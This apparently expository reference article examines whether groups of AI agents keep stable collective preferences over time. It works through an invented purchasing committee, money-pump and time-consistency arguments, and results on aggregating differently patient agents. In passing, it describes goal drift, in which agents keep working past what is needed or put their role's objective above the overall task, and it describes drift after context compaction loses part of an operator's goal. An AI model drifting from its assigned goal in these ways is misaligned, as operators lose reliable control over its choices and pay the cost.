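# Preference stability over time in long-running multi-agent AI systems

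## What does it mean for a group of AI agents to have preferences over time?

Preference stability over time is the extent to which a decision-maker keeps ranking its options in the same way. This is an old question for people and committees, and it also arises for multi-agent AI systems, in which several AI agents exchange messages or share records and their actions combine into joint outcomes. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), for example, ran five simulated towns in parallel for 15 days. Each agent had a role written into its instructions and three stores of memory, and the agents could change the town's rules by a vote with 70% approval. Nearly every part of such a system can change in that time, so it is not obvious what it would take for the whole to keep the same preferences, or to have any at all.

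### What an agent carries from one episode to the next

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. An agent is a language model inside a software loop that gives it instructions, carries out its tool calls (searching, editing files, sending messages) and feeds the results back. Its context is the text the model is given when it acts. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context, so ten instances can share the same weights but have different histories. An episode is a bounded period of work or a single decision round, after which some of the agent's context carries over and the rest is lost.

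Most of what agents lose is context, because context has a size limit. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's Claude models, describes an agent that has to read eight review articles of about 41,000 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). The total is roughly 330,000 tokens, more than the agent can usefully hold. Developers can clear old tool results and keep only a record that each call took place. They can also turn on compaction, which replaces the whole transcript with a summary, by default at 150,000 tokens, and which the guide calls "lossy by design". Neither method carries memory into the next session, which starts with no memory of the work unless the agent wrote notes to storage outside its context.

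Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents one such store, a directory of files that the model can create, edit, rename and delete. A standing instruction tells the model to assume that its context "might be reset at any moment". Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a sturdier arrangement that keeps a complete log of events outside the running process. If the process crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event.

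Apart from the weights, what persists in these agents is text stored elsewhere. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes an extreme case, an agent called Ada that runs on Claude Sonnet and whose continuity comes entirely from outside records. Software adds a document describing Ada's values, voice and style of reasoning to every session, and a fixed sentence of identity to every call. In principle, a different model could take over the same records, and whether it would still be Ada depends on what counts as the agent. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six ways to draw the boundary of an AI self, including the weights, the instance, the character and the whole surrounding system. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers links what we talk to with a thread of conversational memory. For tracking a group, it is enough to adopt the convention that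 an agent keeps its name as long as it keeps its position in the system, however many instances fill that position in turn.

### What counts as the group's preference

*Preferences* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats a preference as a subjective comparison, "agent X prefers this to that", where the agent can be an individual or a collective. Philosophers disagree about what makes such a statement true. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states, but the same entry notes that economists have largely not followed him. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes competing views of what it takes for a language agent to have desires. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has desires if its behaviour makes good sense as the behaviour of something with those desires.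 On a rival view, the desire lies in a sentence stored in the agent's memory, beginning "You desire that".

In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a command opens a preferences file and replaces "Favorite color: blue" with "Favorite color: green". On the stored-sentence view, the edit immediately changes a desire, whereas on a choice-based view it changes nothing until some choice comes out differently.

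The choice-based view is more useful for groups because anyone can count a multi-agent system's joint choices, whereas its files may contain any statement, including several that contradict each other. In the rest of this report, "collective preference" means the ranking of options that best predicts the system's joint choices under its decision procedure. This definition leaves open whether anything in the system really wants something. Chalmers uses the term "quasi-desires" for much the same reason.

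The members' own accounts of what they value are easy to collect but a poor guide to the group's preferences. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared how 24 single models ranked 16 values in the abstract with how they chose in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side in both settings, the rank correlation for one large Llama model was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 once the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, which filtered out its weaker opinions. When models could also abstain in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few firm choices remained to correlate. Putting a model's stated ranking into its instructions did not reliably make its choices match that ranking. There is little reason to expect values recorded in the minutes of a meeting between several such models to be a better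 guide to their choices. A group that must decide something every week is also always forced to choose, so its decisions can look like a firm ranking even when its members are close to indifferent.

Choices with consequences are better evidence of preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 individual models choose between two tasks and then start the one they had picked. The choices showed real regularities, and the more capable models had fewer circular preferences. But several models strongly favoured an option because of its position in the prompt, and the researchers had to estimate and remove that bias.

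The operator's written goal is also a poor substitute for the group's ranking. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "goal drift" for agents that keep searching a topic after they have found what they need and, in groups, for agents that put their role's objective above the overall task. *Drift No More?* (2025) uses "drift" for the distance between a model's replies and a user's instructions as a conversation goes on, which levelled off in its tests. Both uses measure departure from an instruction, whereas preference drift is a lasting change from the group's own earlier collective preference that is not explained by sampling noise, relevant new information or an authorised change of goal. A group could therefore ignore its operator from the first day without drifting, or drift towards what its operator had wanted from the start.

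### The purchasing committee

An invented example makes this easier to handle. Three agents buy parts for a factory, and each week they choose among suppliers A, B and C. The operator has told them to keep the factory supplied at the lowest total cost, counting late deliveries as a cost. Agent 1 chairs the committee and works out total cost. Agent 2 looks after the quality of the parts and agent 3 after security of supply, and their rankings differ accordingly:

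- Agent 1: A, then B, then C
- Agent 2: B, then C, then A
- Agent 3: C, then A, then B

(*Arrow's Theorem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses this classic pattern to introduce the problems of group choice.) Each agent votes for its favourite available supplier. A supplier with a majority wins, and if none has a majority, the chair's vote decides.

A single order reveals only the committee's top option. The rest of the ranking shows when a supplier has nothing to sell.

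| On offer | Votes of agents 1, 2, 3 | Order goes to |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, B, C | A (chair decides) |
| A, B | A, B, A | A |
| B, C | B, B, C | B |
| A, C | A, C, C | C |

The ranking A, B, C predicts three of the four rows, more than any other ranking. If each row counts equally, that ranking is the committee's collective preference. The ranking fails to predict the last row because of how voting works, and it would fail even if the committee met only once.

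The following notation is this reference's own. Write $v_{i,t}$ for the vote of agent $i$ in episode $t$ and $x_t$ for the committee's choice:

$$v_{i,t} \sim D_{i,t}(\,\cdot \mid r_{i,t},\, c_{i,t},\, M_t), \qquad x_t = F_t(v_{1,t}, v_{2,t}, v_{3,t};\, r_t)$$

Each agent's vote is a random draw whose odds depend on the agent's disposition, role, context and shared memory. A rule then turns the three votes into one order. The rule needs $r_t$, the list of who holds which role, to identify the chair. Each term can change while the others stay fixed.

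| Term | Meaning | A change in this term alone |
|---|---|---|
| $D_{i,t}$ | Disposition: how likely each vote is, given the text the agent reads | The operator puts a different model in seat 3 |
| $r_{i,t}$ | Role | The chair passes from agent 1 to agent 2 |
| $c_{i,t}$ | Context | Compaction shortens agent 1's history |
| $M_t$ | Shared memory: records that several agents can read or write | An agent tidies the supplier file and deletes a line |
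| $F_t$ | Aggregation rule | A coin toss replaces the chair's deciding vote |

The role text and anything an agent fetches from shared memory are also part of its context. The notation lists them separately because people can change them separately, and $c$ stands for the rest of the context. The rule $F$ belongs to social choice theory, which List, in *Social choice theory* (2013), describes as the study of how individual inputs such as votes combine into collective outputs.

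The operator's goal has no symbol of its own because it affects the committee's choice only through the texts that state it. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the closest published model, which instead includes the task specification as a separate input, alongside what an agent observes and what it retrieves from memory. The model treats that specification as fixed within a task. That seems right for a single task, but over months of purchasing, a summary can shorten the sentence that states the goal, just as it can shorten any other text. The survey also divides the upkeep of memory into formation (what to extract from the work), evolution (what to merge or discard) and retrieval (what to bring back). Any of these can change what an agent reads next week, even if nobody has changed the goal.

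### Four reasons for a switch from A to B

Suppose the committee has been buying from A, and in week 20 the order goes to B.

A single odd order may be chance. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats a model's choice as a draw from a set of probabilities. A model that is indifferent between two options, and has no bias towards the first one listed, should choose each with probability one half. Suppose agent 1, the chair, is not quite indifferent and, given the same text each week, votes for A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Agent 2 votes for B, so the committee buys from B whenever the chair does too, which is one week in five on average, even though nothing has changed. The chance of at least one such week in ten is about 89%. An operator who treats every odd order as a change of preference will keep finding changes that did not happen, so detecting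 drift requires statistical tests.

New information about A differs because it can change the vote without changing the committee's goal, which is the lowest total cost. Agent 1 ranks the suppliers by expected total cost per batch. A charges €100 a batch and delivers late one week in twenty, B charges €96 and is late one week in five, and C charges €110 and is never late. Each late delivery costs the factory €60, so the expected totals are €103 for A, €108 for B and €110 for C. If A's record worsens to three late weeks in ten, its expected cost rises to €118. Agent 1 then ranks A last, which gives B two votes.

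Or the operator may have authorised a new goal, such as putting the quality of parts first. Agent 1 then adopts agent 2's ranking, and B wins again. Whether this kind of switch is drift depends on who has the authority to change the goal. The agents in *Emergence World* could amend their own rules by vote. If an operator gives the purchasing committee that power, a new goal its members vote in is authorised; otherwise, a lasting switch that follows from the same vote is drift.

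In the last case, nobody has issued a new goal, and A delivers as punctually as before. In week 19, compaction shortened agent 1's history, and the summary kept the price list but lost the sentence about late deliveries. Judging on price alone, agent 1 votes for B, at €96, and writes in the shared supplier file that B is the cheapest. The instances that later fill the seat read the file and vote the same way. This is preference drift, although each vote was reasonable given the text the agent had.

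Whether the cause is news, a new goal or drift, the committee buys from B whenever B is on offer and from C when the choice is between A and C, so observing more orders will not distinguish the three cases. It helps to show all three agents the operator's current goal and the true delivery record again, because the committee that lost a sentence then returns to A, while the other two committees stay with B. This check can miss drift caused by a new model in the chair's seat, since that model may read the restored sentence and still give it little weight.

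### When the group changes and its members do not

Suppose that in the first week only the chair changes, passing from agent 1 to agent 2. The three-way split now goes to B, the other rows of the table stay the same, and the ranking that fits best is B, C, A. The collective preference has changed although no member's has. If the change lasts, it counts as drift, because nobody authorised a new goal, only a new chair. Although this may look too strict, excusing every change that follows from an approved reshuffle would also excuse unforeseen ones, which an operator would particularly want to hear about.

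Members' preferences can also change while the group's ranking stays the same. Suppose agent 1 remains chair and the model in seat 3 is replaced with one that ranks A first, then B, then C. The new model's view of C is nearly the opposite of its predecessor's, yet with all three suppliers on offer the order still goes to A, and the collective ranking is still A, B, C. A researcher who interviewed the agents individually would report a large change, while one who read only the weekly orders would report none. But A now has a majority, so passing the chair to agent 2 would have sent the order to B a week earlier but now would not.

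## When is a change in a group's preferences irrational?

Calling a change "drift" only describes it, and we need a further argument to show that the committee did anything irrational when it lost a sentence and moved from A to B. Philosophers and economists have proposed several standards of diachronic rationality, meaning standards for how attitudes and choices at different times should fit together. They developed most of these for individual people, so applying them to the purchasing committee requires some adaptation.

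### Paying to go round in a circle

A money pump is a series of trades, each attractive at the time, that leaves the trader with what it started with, minus some money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the standard version for someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with A, this person swaps A for C, then C for B, and then pays a small sum to swap B for A. The committee's votes on pairs of suppliers form this cycle, so a broker could take money from it this way without any change in its preferences. The fault lies in how the votes combine, which the next section covers.

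A pump over time requires a change of preference rather than a cycle. Suppose next year's contract covers 20 batches, ten from A and ten from B. Agent 2 always votes to move batches to B and agent 3 always votes to move them to A, so agent 1 decides. In week 10, agent 1 still counts late deliveries, which makes a batch from A €5 cheaper than one from B. The committee knows from a trial run that compaction in week 19 will drop the sentence about late deliveries. Agent 1 will then go by list prices, which make B €4 cheaper.

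In week 10 a broker offers to move B's ten batches to A for a fee of €20. Agent 1 expects to save €50 and accepts. In week 20 the broker offers to move ten batches back to B for another €20. Agent 1 now expects to save €40 and accepts again. The committee has the contract it started with and is €40 poorer. It is worse off by both its week 10 preferences and its week 20 preferences.

If the broker makes the week-20 offer only to a committee that accepted in week 10, foresight is enough. The committee can see that it will undo the trade, so it refuses the first offer and keeps its money. But foresight doesn't help if the broker makes both offers whatever the committee does. This version has the structure of a well-known case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a young Russian nobleman gives money to left-wing causes, knowing that in later life he will give the same amount to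 right-wing ones and cancel the effect. The committee's position looks like this, with each outcome compared to making no trades:

| Trades made | Value as judged in week 10 | Value as judged in week 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | €0 | €0 |
| Week 10 only | +€30 | −€60 |
| Week 20 only | −€70 | +€20 |
| Both | −€40 | −€40 |

In week 10, the committee does better by trading, whether or not it will trade again (+€30 instead of €0 if it won't, −€40 instead of −€70 if it will). The same is true in week 20. So it knowingly makes both trades, although in both weeks it would prefer to have made neither.

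Another reply is resolute choice, in which the committee decides in week 10 to make neither trade and keeps to that decision in week 20, even though trading then looks better. This would save the €40. But agent 1 would have to vote in week 20 for an option it ranks lower, and it's unclear what reason it has to do so, since it could keep the €20 gain from trading alone.

An agent can have grounds to accept outside restraint without a reason to care about its earlier preferences. The essay *Rational choice* proposes that a pattern of choices is irrational if some series of decisions would lead the agent to an outcome it would not have picked at the outset from all those available. Its example is a party guest who wants exactly one glass of wine but takes more whenever the choice is between less and more. A guest who can predict this would accept the host's offer to limit him to one glass. The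 argument works because the guest has one fixed pattern of choices and can see that it defeats his own aim. The drifting committee has one pattern before week 19 and a different one afterwards. Someone could tell it in week 20 that the committee of week 10 would have disapproved, but that matters only if it already has a reason to care about its earlier preferences.

Exposure to the pump also can't distinguish drift from a legitimate change of goal. If the operator announces in week 10 that only list prices will count from week 19, the change is authorised, but the broker makes just as much money.

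### Time consistency, stationarity and time invariance

Economists tend to start from plans instead of trades. Preferences are time consistent if the plan an agent judges best in advance still seems best when the time comes to act, provided the agent has learned nothing relevant in between. Two other properties are easily confused with this one. Stationarity means that, viewed from any one date, the choice between two rewards depends only on the rewards and the delay between them. Time invariance means that the ranking of rewards at given delays from the present does not depend on the calendar date.

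Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, gives formal definitions of all three. Write $(x, s)$ for a payment of $x$ in week $s$, and $\sim_t$ for indifference as judged in week $t$. For all amounts $x$ and $y$, all weeks $t$ and $t'$, and all delays $d$ and $e$ of zero or more:

$$\text{Stationarity:}\quad (x, t+d) \sim_t (y, t+e) \iff (x, t'+d) \sim_t (y, t'+e)$$

$$\text{Time invariance:}\quad (x, t+d) \sim_t (y, t+e) \iff (x, t'+d) \sim_{t'} (y, t'+e)$$

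$$\text{Time consistency:}\quad (x, t+d) \sim_t (y, t+e) \iff (x, t+d) \sim_{t'} (y, t+e)$$

Stationarity shifts the payment dates with the date of judgment fixed, time consistency shifts the date of judgment with the payment dates fixed, and time invariance shifts both together. Any two of these properties therefore imply the third. For example, time invariance takes us from the left-hand side to $(x, t'+d) \sim_{t'} (y, t'+e)$. Stationarity, applied to judgments made in week $t'$, then shifts the payments back to their original dates, which gives time consistency.

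A committee that lacks one of the properties must therefore lack at least two. Suppose a supplier offers a rebate of €500 in some week or €520 a week later, and consider three committees:

| Committee | Stationary | Time invariant | Time consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes money at once, but is patient about distant dates | No | Yes | No |
| Is patient, except that it knows it will be short of cash in week 30 | No | No | Yes |
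| Is patient about all dates until a new, impatient model takes a seat in week 20 | Yes | No | No |

In week 10 the always-tempted committee plans to wait for €520 in week 31, but in week 30 it takes the €500. It keeps abandoning its plans, although its attitude to delay has never changed. The committee that expects a shortage wants the €500 in week 30, wants to wait in other weeks, and never overturns a plan. Only the committee with the new model has drifted in the sense this reference uses. Time consistency is a poor test for drift because a committee with steady habits can also fail it. Whether the tempted committee's ranking changes also depends on how an observer lists the options. It changes if they are "€500 in week 30" and "€520 in week 31", but not if they are "€500 now" and "€520 in a week".

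Stationarity is a weak standard of rationality. The blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* describes someone whose preferences about wine violate stationarity but who never disagrees with their future self about whether to have wine on day 10. This person does not seem to have done anything wrong. Time consistency is a more appealing standard, because a plan is of little use to an agent that will predictably reject it. For example, if the tempted committee budgets for €520, the factory will be €20 short.

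Halevy also tested individual people on all three properties. Students at the University of British Columbia chose between $10 or $100 immediately and a slightly different sum a week later. They were also offered the same choice with both payments delayed by four weeks, and four weeks later, when the earlier payment had become immediate, they chose again. More than half of the students were time consistent, but only three-quarters of that group made stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences, so a constant weakness for immediate money cannot explain their reversals, and their preferences must have changed between the two sessions. The students chose alone, so we can't infer from the experiment how often groups behave this way.

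### Reasons to keep to a plan

The philosophers Michael Bratman and Luca Ferrero start from the fact that deliberation takes time and effort. A committee that reopened the choice of supplier every week would have little time for anything else, and the factory could never buy tools that fit only A's parts. A settled intention lets everyone get on with the next step. In *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, Ferrero (2012) treats an intention held in memory as a summary of earlier reasoning, which the agent can use without going through that reasoning again.

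Ferrero proposes a rule for intentions of this kind. Suppose an agent with limited resources for deliberation remembers an intention. If the agent believes that it remembers the intention correctly and that the intention is still warranted, it ought to keep the intention unless it adopts an alternative that it considers equally well supported. To judge whether the intention is still warranted, the agent asks whether it is in a better position to decide now than when it formed the intention, instead of repeating the original deliberation.

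Ferrero's rule matters in the case of the lost sentence. Suppose the supplier file still contains the instruction "buy from A this year" but not the reason for it. In week 20, agent 1 looks at the list prices and switches to B because it seems cheaper. If agent 1 knows that a summary has replaced its history, it should realise that it is in a worse position to decide than the committee was in week 1. It has less information and no news about either supplier, so it should stay with A. On this view the switch was a mistake, even though agent 1 reasoned correctly from the prices it saw.

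But the rule doesn't apply if compaction removed the plan along with the reason. Ferrero accepts that an agent that has forgotten an intention isn't open to this kind of criticism, though the forgetting may be a fault of another kind. So the committee could escape the charge of irrationality by keeping worse records, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to use the rule as a standard for AI systems.

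Bratman's rule is stricter. It says that an agent is irrational if it abandons an intention while remaining confident that its grounds adequately support it. The two rules disagree about ties. Suppose A goes out of business, and the committee cannot say whether B's better quality outweighs C's greater reliability. Some philosophers think that in such cases neither option is better but the two aren't equal, because a slight improvement to one does not settle the matter (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dynamic Choice*). Now suppose the committee chooses B, then C, then B again, with no new information.

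Bratman calls this "brute shuffling" and thinks it undermines an agent's ability to govern itself over time. Ferrero replies that at each moment the committee intends something it has adequate reason to do. If the options are still tied after everything it has spent on B, staying with B just because of that spending is the sunk-cost fallacy. If the waste adds up over a year, the committee has a good practical reason to adopt a policy of staying put, but no single switch is irrational. Ferrero seems right about a single switch, but for a committee that meets every week, the policy is what matters, and the two views lead to nearly the same advice about it.

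### Judging each moment by itself

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Brian Hedden denies that rationality includes any rules that make the attitudes you ought to have now depend directly on your attitudes at other times. He also argues that your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes should play the same role in your thinking as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

Hedden argues that changes in one person's beliefs over time should be judged by the same standard as differences between people. He considers an apparent counterexample. Fickle Frank is a physicist who changes his interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day for no reason, while the participants at a conference in Frankfurt hold all of these interpretations at once. Frank looks irrational and the participants don't. Hedden explains that the participants have different evidence, whereas Frank's evidence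 is the same all day. If the participants shared all their evidence, they too ought to agree.

One argument for the view starts from a thought experiment in which a machine destroys a traveller in New York and builds exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original traveller, but we can work out what each duplicate should believe from her evidence alone. Duplicating people is science fiction, but an operator can easily start two AI instances from the same transcript. Which instance is really agent 1 has no obvious bearing on how either should vote.

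In another argument, a coin toss sends you to Shangri-La either through the mountains or by sea. If you go by sea, its guardians will replace your memory of the journey with a memory of the mountains. You go through the mountains, and on the way you are certain of it. Hedden argues that once you arrive you should be only 50% confident that you did, since you would have the same memory either way. You have learned nothing new, but your evidence has become weaker. Agent 1 has also lost evidence by week 20, so on this view its vote for B can be rational.

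Hedden also has a reply to the money pump, though he aimed it at a similar argument about beliefs. In that argument, a person whose confidence changes in the wrong way accepts bets at two times that together guarantee a loss of $5. Hedden compares this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He says that neither prisoner is irrational, and that the pair isn't irrational as a group either. Insisting that two stages of one person must be judged differently assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. The committee's table of trades has the same structure, and the comparison is even closer if new instances have replaced all three voters by week 20.

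However, Hedden's paper is about belief, and he leaves preferences for later work. He thinks that a body of evidence supports exactly one state of belief, which explains why people with steady evidence ordinarily have steady beliefs without any rule requiring it. The same claim about preferences is much harder to accept. Delivery records can show how often A is late, but not how much quality should count against price. The operator's goal mostly settles that for the purchasing committee. A group that sets its own goals has nothing comparable, so its preferences could keep changing indefinitely without breaking a time-slice rule.

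Other philosophers reject the view outright. Podgorski (2016) argues that the rules of rationality all govern processes that unfold over time. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends at least one such rule, that agents should fill in the details of their partial plans. A committee that decides to buy from A but never settles the quantities breaks this rule, even though none of its preferences has changed.

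*If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?* takes the more conciliatory view that we object to fickleness because it makes people hard to predict, and therefore bad teammates. This explanation fits the committee well, since the factory manager has to schedule work around its orders and can complain that it is unreliable without deciding whether it is irrational.

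### What changes when the subject is a group

A group can restrain its later self through its separate members and outside parties, as well as through the habits and reminders that a person often has to rely on. The committee could sign a contract in week 10 that charges €25 for moving any batches after week 19. The later committee would then not make the week-20 trade, which is worth only €20 to it. The week-10 committee could trade alone and get its favourite outcome, which the later committee values at −€60, so the contract doesn't produce the compromise in which nobody trades. Binding settles the conflict in favour of whoever acts first. Here that is good for the operator, because the earlier committee still remembers the cost of late deliveries. If the earlier committee had been the one with the faulty summary, the contract would have enforced its mistake.

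An internal rule is weaker than a contract with an outsider. The committee could require a unanimous vote to change suppliers, but if a simple majority can repeal that requirement, it won't restrain a majority for long. Any such device also has to let the committee respond to news. If A starts to deliver late three weeks in ten, every batch the contract keeps with A costs €10 more than one from B. Sometimes a reminder is enough. Ferrero recommends reminders for small and reversible changes, and here someone could write the cost of late deliveries into the supplier file. For a massive and permanent change like the Russian nobleman's, he thinks one can only treat one's future conduct "as if it were that of a different agent".

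A group that breaks a plan may also harm particular members. In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal (2018) imagine 60-year-old twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune. A planner gives each half. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her share, while Bertha has saved much of hers. A time-invariant planner looks only at the future, treats the sisters' claims as equal, and takes money from Bertha to equalize their holdings. A time-consistent planner leaves the original division alone. Millner and Heal expect most people to find the first planner unfair to Bertha.

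The purchasing committee would do something similar if it gave each agent a budget for the year and then redistributed what was left every month. Whether an AI agent can be wronged is disputed, but the quality department that agent 2 represents could certainly complain. This objection is about fairness. Breaking a promise can wrong somebody even if no rule of rationality forbids it, so someone who accepts the time-slice view can make the objection too.

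The twins remain the same two people over time. Millner and Heal contrast them with a nation that owns a large oil deposit, where only the citizens alive in each period vote on how much to extract. They think time invariance is a more plausible description of such a group, since each generation goes through the same procedure, but they don't claim that the group's preferences ought to be time invariant. The mix of attitudes also has to stay the same from one generation to the next. A committee of AI agents can look like the twins on an organisation chart but be closer to the nation, because new instances fill the same seats.

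A new instance is less clearly bound by its predecessors' decisions, though it may have to answer for them. *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) argues that people can be responsible for actions they did not perform, and that we would be responsible for most of our past actions even if each agent lasted only a few seconds. By the same reasoning, a new chair could owe the supplier an explanation for breaking an old contract. That is a reason to honour the contract or pay compensation, but it doesn't require the chair to rank A first.

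Ferrero and Hedden give similar advice about the ranking itself. A newcomer has no memory of the plan, but it can treat a trustworthy record much as Ferrero's agent treats a remembered intention. Hedden would have it treat the earlier committee like any other source of expertise. On both views, the newcomer should defer if its predecessors knew more than it does, and may reopen the question if it now knows more than they did. The old decision is evidence about which supplier is best, but it gets no extra weight because the same committee made it.

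### Which changes are irrational on each view

The standards classify the same changes differently. In the table, "exposed" means a broker who foresees the change could profit from it, which counts as a sign of irrationality in the money-pump argument.

| Change | Money pump | Time consistency | Plan-based views | Time-slice view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's deliveries get worse | No fault | No fault | No fault | No fault |
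| The operator announces a new goal | Exposed | Violated | No fault, since the old plan has lost its warrant | No fault |
| Compaction drops a sentence | Exposed | Violated | Irrational if the plan survives and the agent knows it has lost information | No fault |
| A model with different priorities takes the deciding seat | Exposed | Violated | No fault if the change is large enough to amount to a different agent | No fault |
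| The committee switches between tied suppliers | No fault unless it pays to switch | No fault | Irrational for Bratman; for Ferrero, only a wasteful policy | No fault |

The standards disagree most about compaction. On a plan-based view, whether a change after compaction is irrational depends on what the records still contain. The two standards that classify a change as irrational when a new model takes over the decision do the same when the operator sets a new goal, so neither can be used to distinguish drift from an authorised change. The operator doesn't need to settle whether a change is irrational before stepping in. If the new model ignores late deliveries and the committee moves to B, the factory pays €5 more per batch than it has to, which is reason enough to intervene.

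## Can consistent members form an inconsistent group?

A group can go back on its plans even when every member would have kept to them. Differences in how much the members care about the future are enough to cause this when the group combines their views in an ordinary way, such as averaging, even if nobody forgets anything, learns anything or leaves. A related problem arises when a group learns something, because its conclusion can depend on whether the members take in the new information before or after they vote.

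### Averaging patient and impatient members

A discount factor measures patience. An agent with a factor of 0.9 values a reward one step away at 0.9 times its immediate value, a reward two steps away at 0.81 times, and so on. Because the factor is the same at every step, the agent's preference between two rewards due at fixed times doesn't change just because they get closer. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) asked what happens when such agents have different factors and must choose together.

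This example has the same structure as one of theirs. A patient agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and an impatient agent with a discount factor of 0.5 share every reward, and a program averages the values they report. The group can have a reward of 10 at some date or 13 one step later. The patient agent always prefers to wait, since 0.9 × 13 is 11.7, and the impatient agent never does, since 0.5 × 13 is 6.5.

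| Steps until the 10 is available | Group's value for the 10 | Group's value for the 13 | Group prefers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.11 | 3.56 | Wait |
| 2 | 5.30 | 5.55 | Wait |
| 1 | 7.00 | 6.89 | Take the 10 |
| 0 | 10.00 | 9.10 | Take the 10 |

The first row, for example, comes from $10 \times (0.9^5 + 0.5^5)/2 = 3.11$ and $13 \times (0.9^6 + 0.5^6)/2 = 3.56$.

The group plans to wait, then abandons the plan one step before the 10 arrives. This happens because the agents' shares of the average change, even though neither agent's preferences do. Five steps ahead, the patient agent values the 10 at 5.90 and the impatient agent at 0.31, so the patient agent's view almost entirely determines the group's choice. Once the 10 is available, both agents value it at 10, and the impatient agent's dislike of waiting counts fully. This group is an example of the always-tempted committee described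 earlier.

Jackson and Yariv prove that every weighted sum of utilities makes the group inconsistent if it gives some weight to two members with different discount factors and all members value immediate rewards alike. The group is always more patient about distant choices than about near ones. If the members' factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group values a reward $t$ steps away at $1/(1+t)$ of its immediate value. This is hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of people who give in to temptation, so an observer who saw only the group's choices might conclude that its members do too.

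### Why a compromise factor doesn't help

Giving the group its own discount factor, such as the average of 0.7, works for choices between single payments, as Jackson and Yariv acknowledge. The group would value the 13 at 9.1 when the 10 was available, so it would take the 10 at any distance and never reverse its choice. This approach fails when the payments fall on three or more dates.

Suppose the group receives 20 at every step, and someone offers to add 4.7 now, take away 14 one step later and add 10 the step after that. The change is worth:

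- to the patient agent, 4.7 − 0.9 × 14 + 0.81 × 10 = +0.2
- to the impatient agent, 4.7 − 0.5 × 14 + 0.25 × 10 = +0.2
- to a group with a factor of 0.7, 4.7 − 0.7 × 14 + 0.49 × 10 = −0.2

Both agents want the change, but the group rejects it. The impatient agent likes the early gain and gives little weight to the later payoffs, while the patient agent values the last payment enough to accept the loss in the middle. One can construct a similar offer for any group discount factor between theirs.

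Jackson and Yariv's main theorem generalises this. If the group's valuation varies smoothly with the rewards, and the group follows its members whenever they all agree, then it can be time consistent, as Jackson and Yariv define this, only if its discount factor equals that of one member. If no two members share a discount factor, that member dictates the group's whole ranking.

Many AI committees vote instead of adding up utilities, but voting keeps a group consistent only in simple cases. When three agents who differ only in patience choose between single payments, the majority always agrees with the agent who has the median discount factor, so the group sticks to its plans. When the options include payments on several dates, majority preferences can form a cycle, and then no single discount factor describes the group.

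Jackson and Yariv also ran a laboratory experiment in which individuals chose on behalf of groups. Tokens of three colours stood for payments at three dates, and the researchers gave group members different discount factors by varying how much cash each colour was worth to them. Three-quarters of the choosers were more patient about distant dates, and fewer than 2% were time consistent. But Millner and Heal object that nobody in the experiment later returned to a plan. The choosers made one-off decisions between fixed streams. Such decisions can show that their preferences were not stationary, but not that they would have broken a plan.

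### Keeping the plan by shifting the weights

The same objection applies to Jackson and Yariv's theorem. Millner and Heal point out that its definition of time consistency combines stationarity and time invariance. A group that gives weight to members with different discount factors can't have stationary preferences, but it can still keep its plans if it gives up time invariance and judges the same choice differently at different dates.

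Millner and Heal work out how. Write $\delta_i$ for member $i$'s discount factor and $w_i(t)$ for its weight at step $t$. The group keeps its plans if

$$w_i(t) = \frac{w_i(0)\,\delta_i^{\,t}}{\sum_j w_j(0)\,\delta_j^{\,t}}$$

At each step, the group multiplies every member's weight by that member's discount factor and rescales the weights to add up to one. In the example, the patient agent's weight rises from 50% to 64%, 76%, 85%, 91% and then 95% at step five. When the 10 becomes available at step five, the group values the 13 at 11.4, so it waits as planned.

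The drawback is that the impatient agent's influence falls from half at the start to 5% by step five and 0.3% by step ten. There is formally no dictator, but the group's choices soon become almost indistinguishable from the patient agent's.

Whether this is unfair depends on how much the starting date matters. The shifting weights have the same effect as judging every later choice from step zero, when both agents had an equal say and the impatient agent hardly cared about step five. One could answer the impatient agent's complaint by saying it has already received what it bargained for. That is plausible for Millner and Heal's twins, whose inheritance arrived on a particular day, but harder to defend for a committee that has been running for months, because step zero may be only the date of the last restart. If the operator restarts the system at step five with equal weights, the group takes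 the 10.

In a 2023 correction to Millner and Heal, Wei Ma showed that their formula always ensures time consistency but isn't always the only one that does. It is the only one if all members have different discount rates, as in this example. If two members have the same rate and value rewards the same way, the group can move weight from one to the other without affecting any choice.

In *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, Alcalá (2016) derives the same shifting weights from a different model, in which people with different discount factors own productive capital together and decide at each date how much to consume, how to divide it and how much to save. In efficient plans, where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, the weights follow the multiply-and-rescale rule, and the group's preferences are time consistent but not stationary. The shifting weights can therefore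 result from efficient sharing rather than being an arbitrary device for enforcing a plan.

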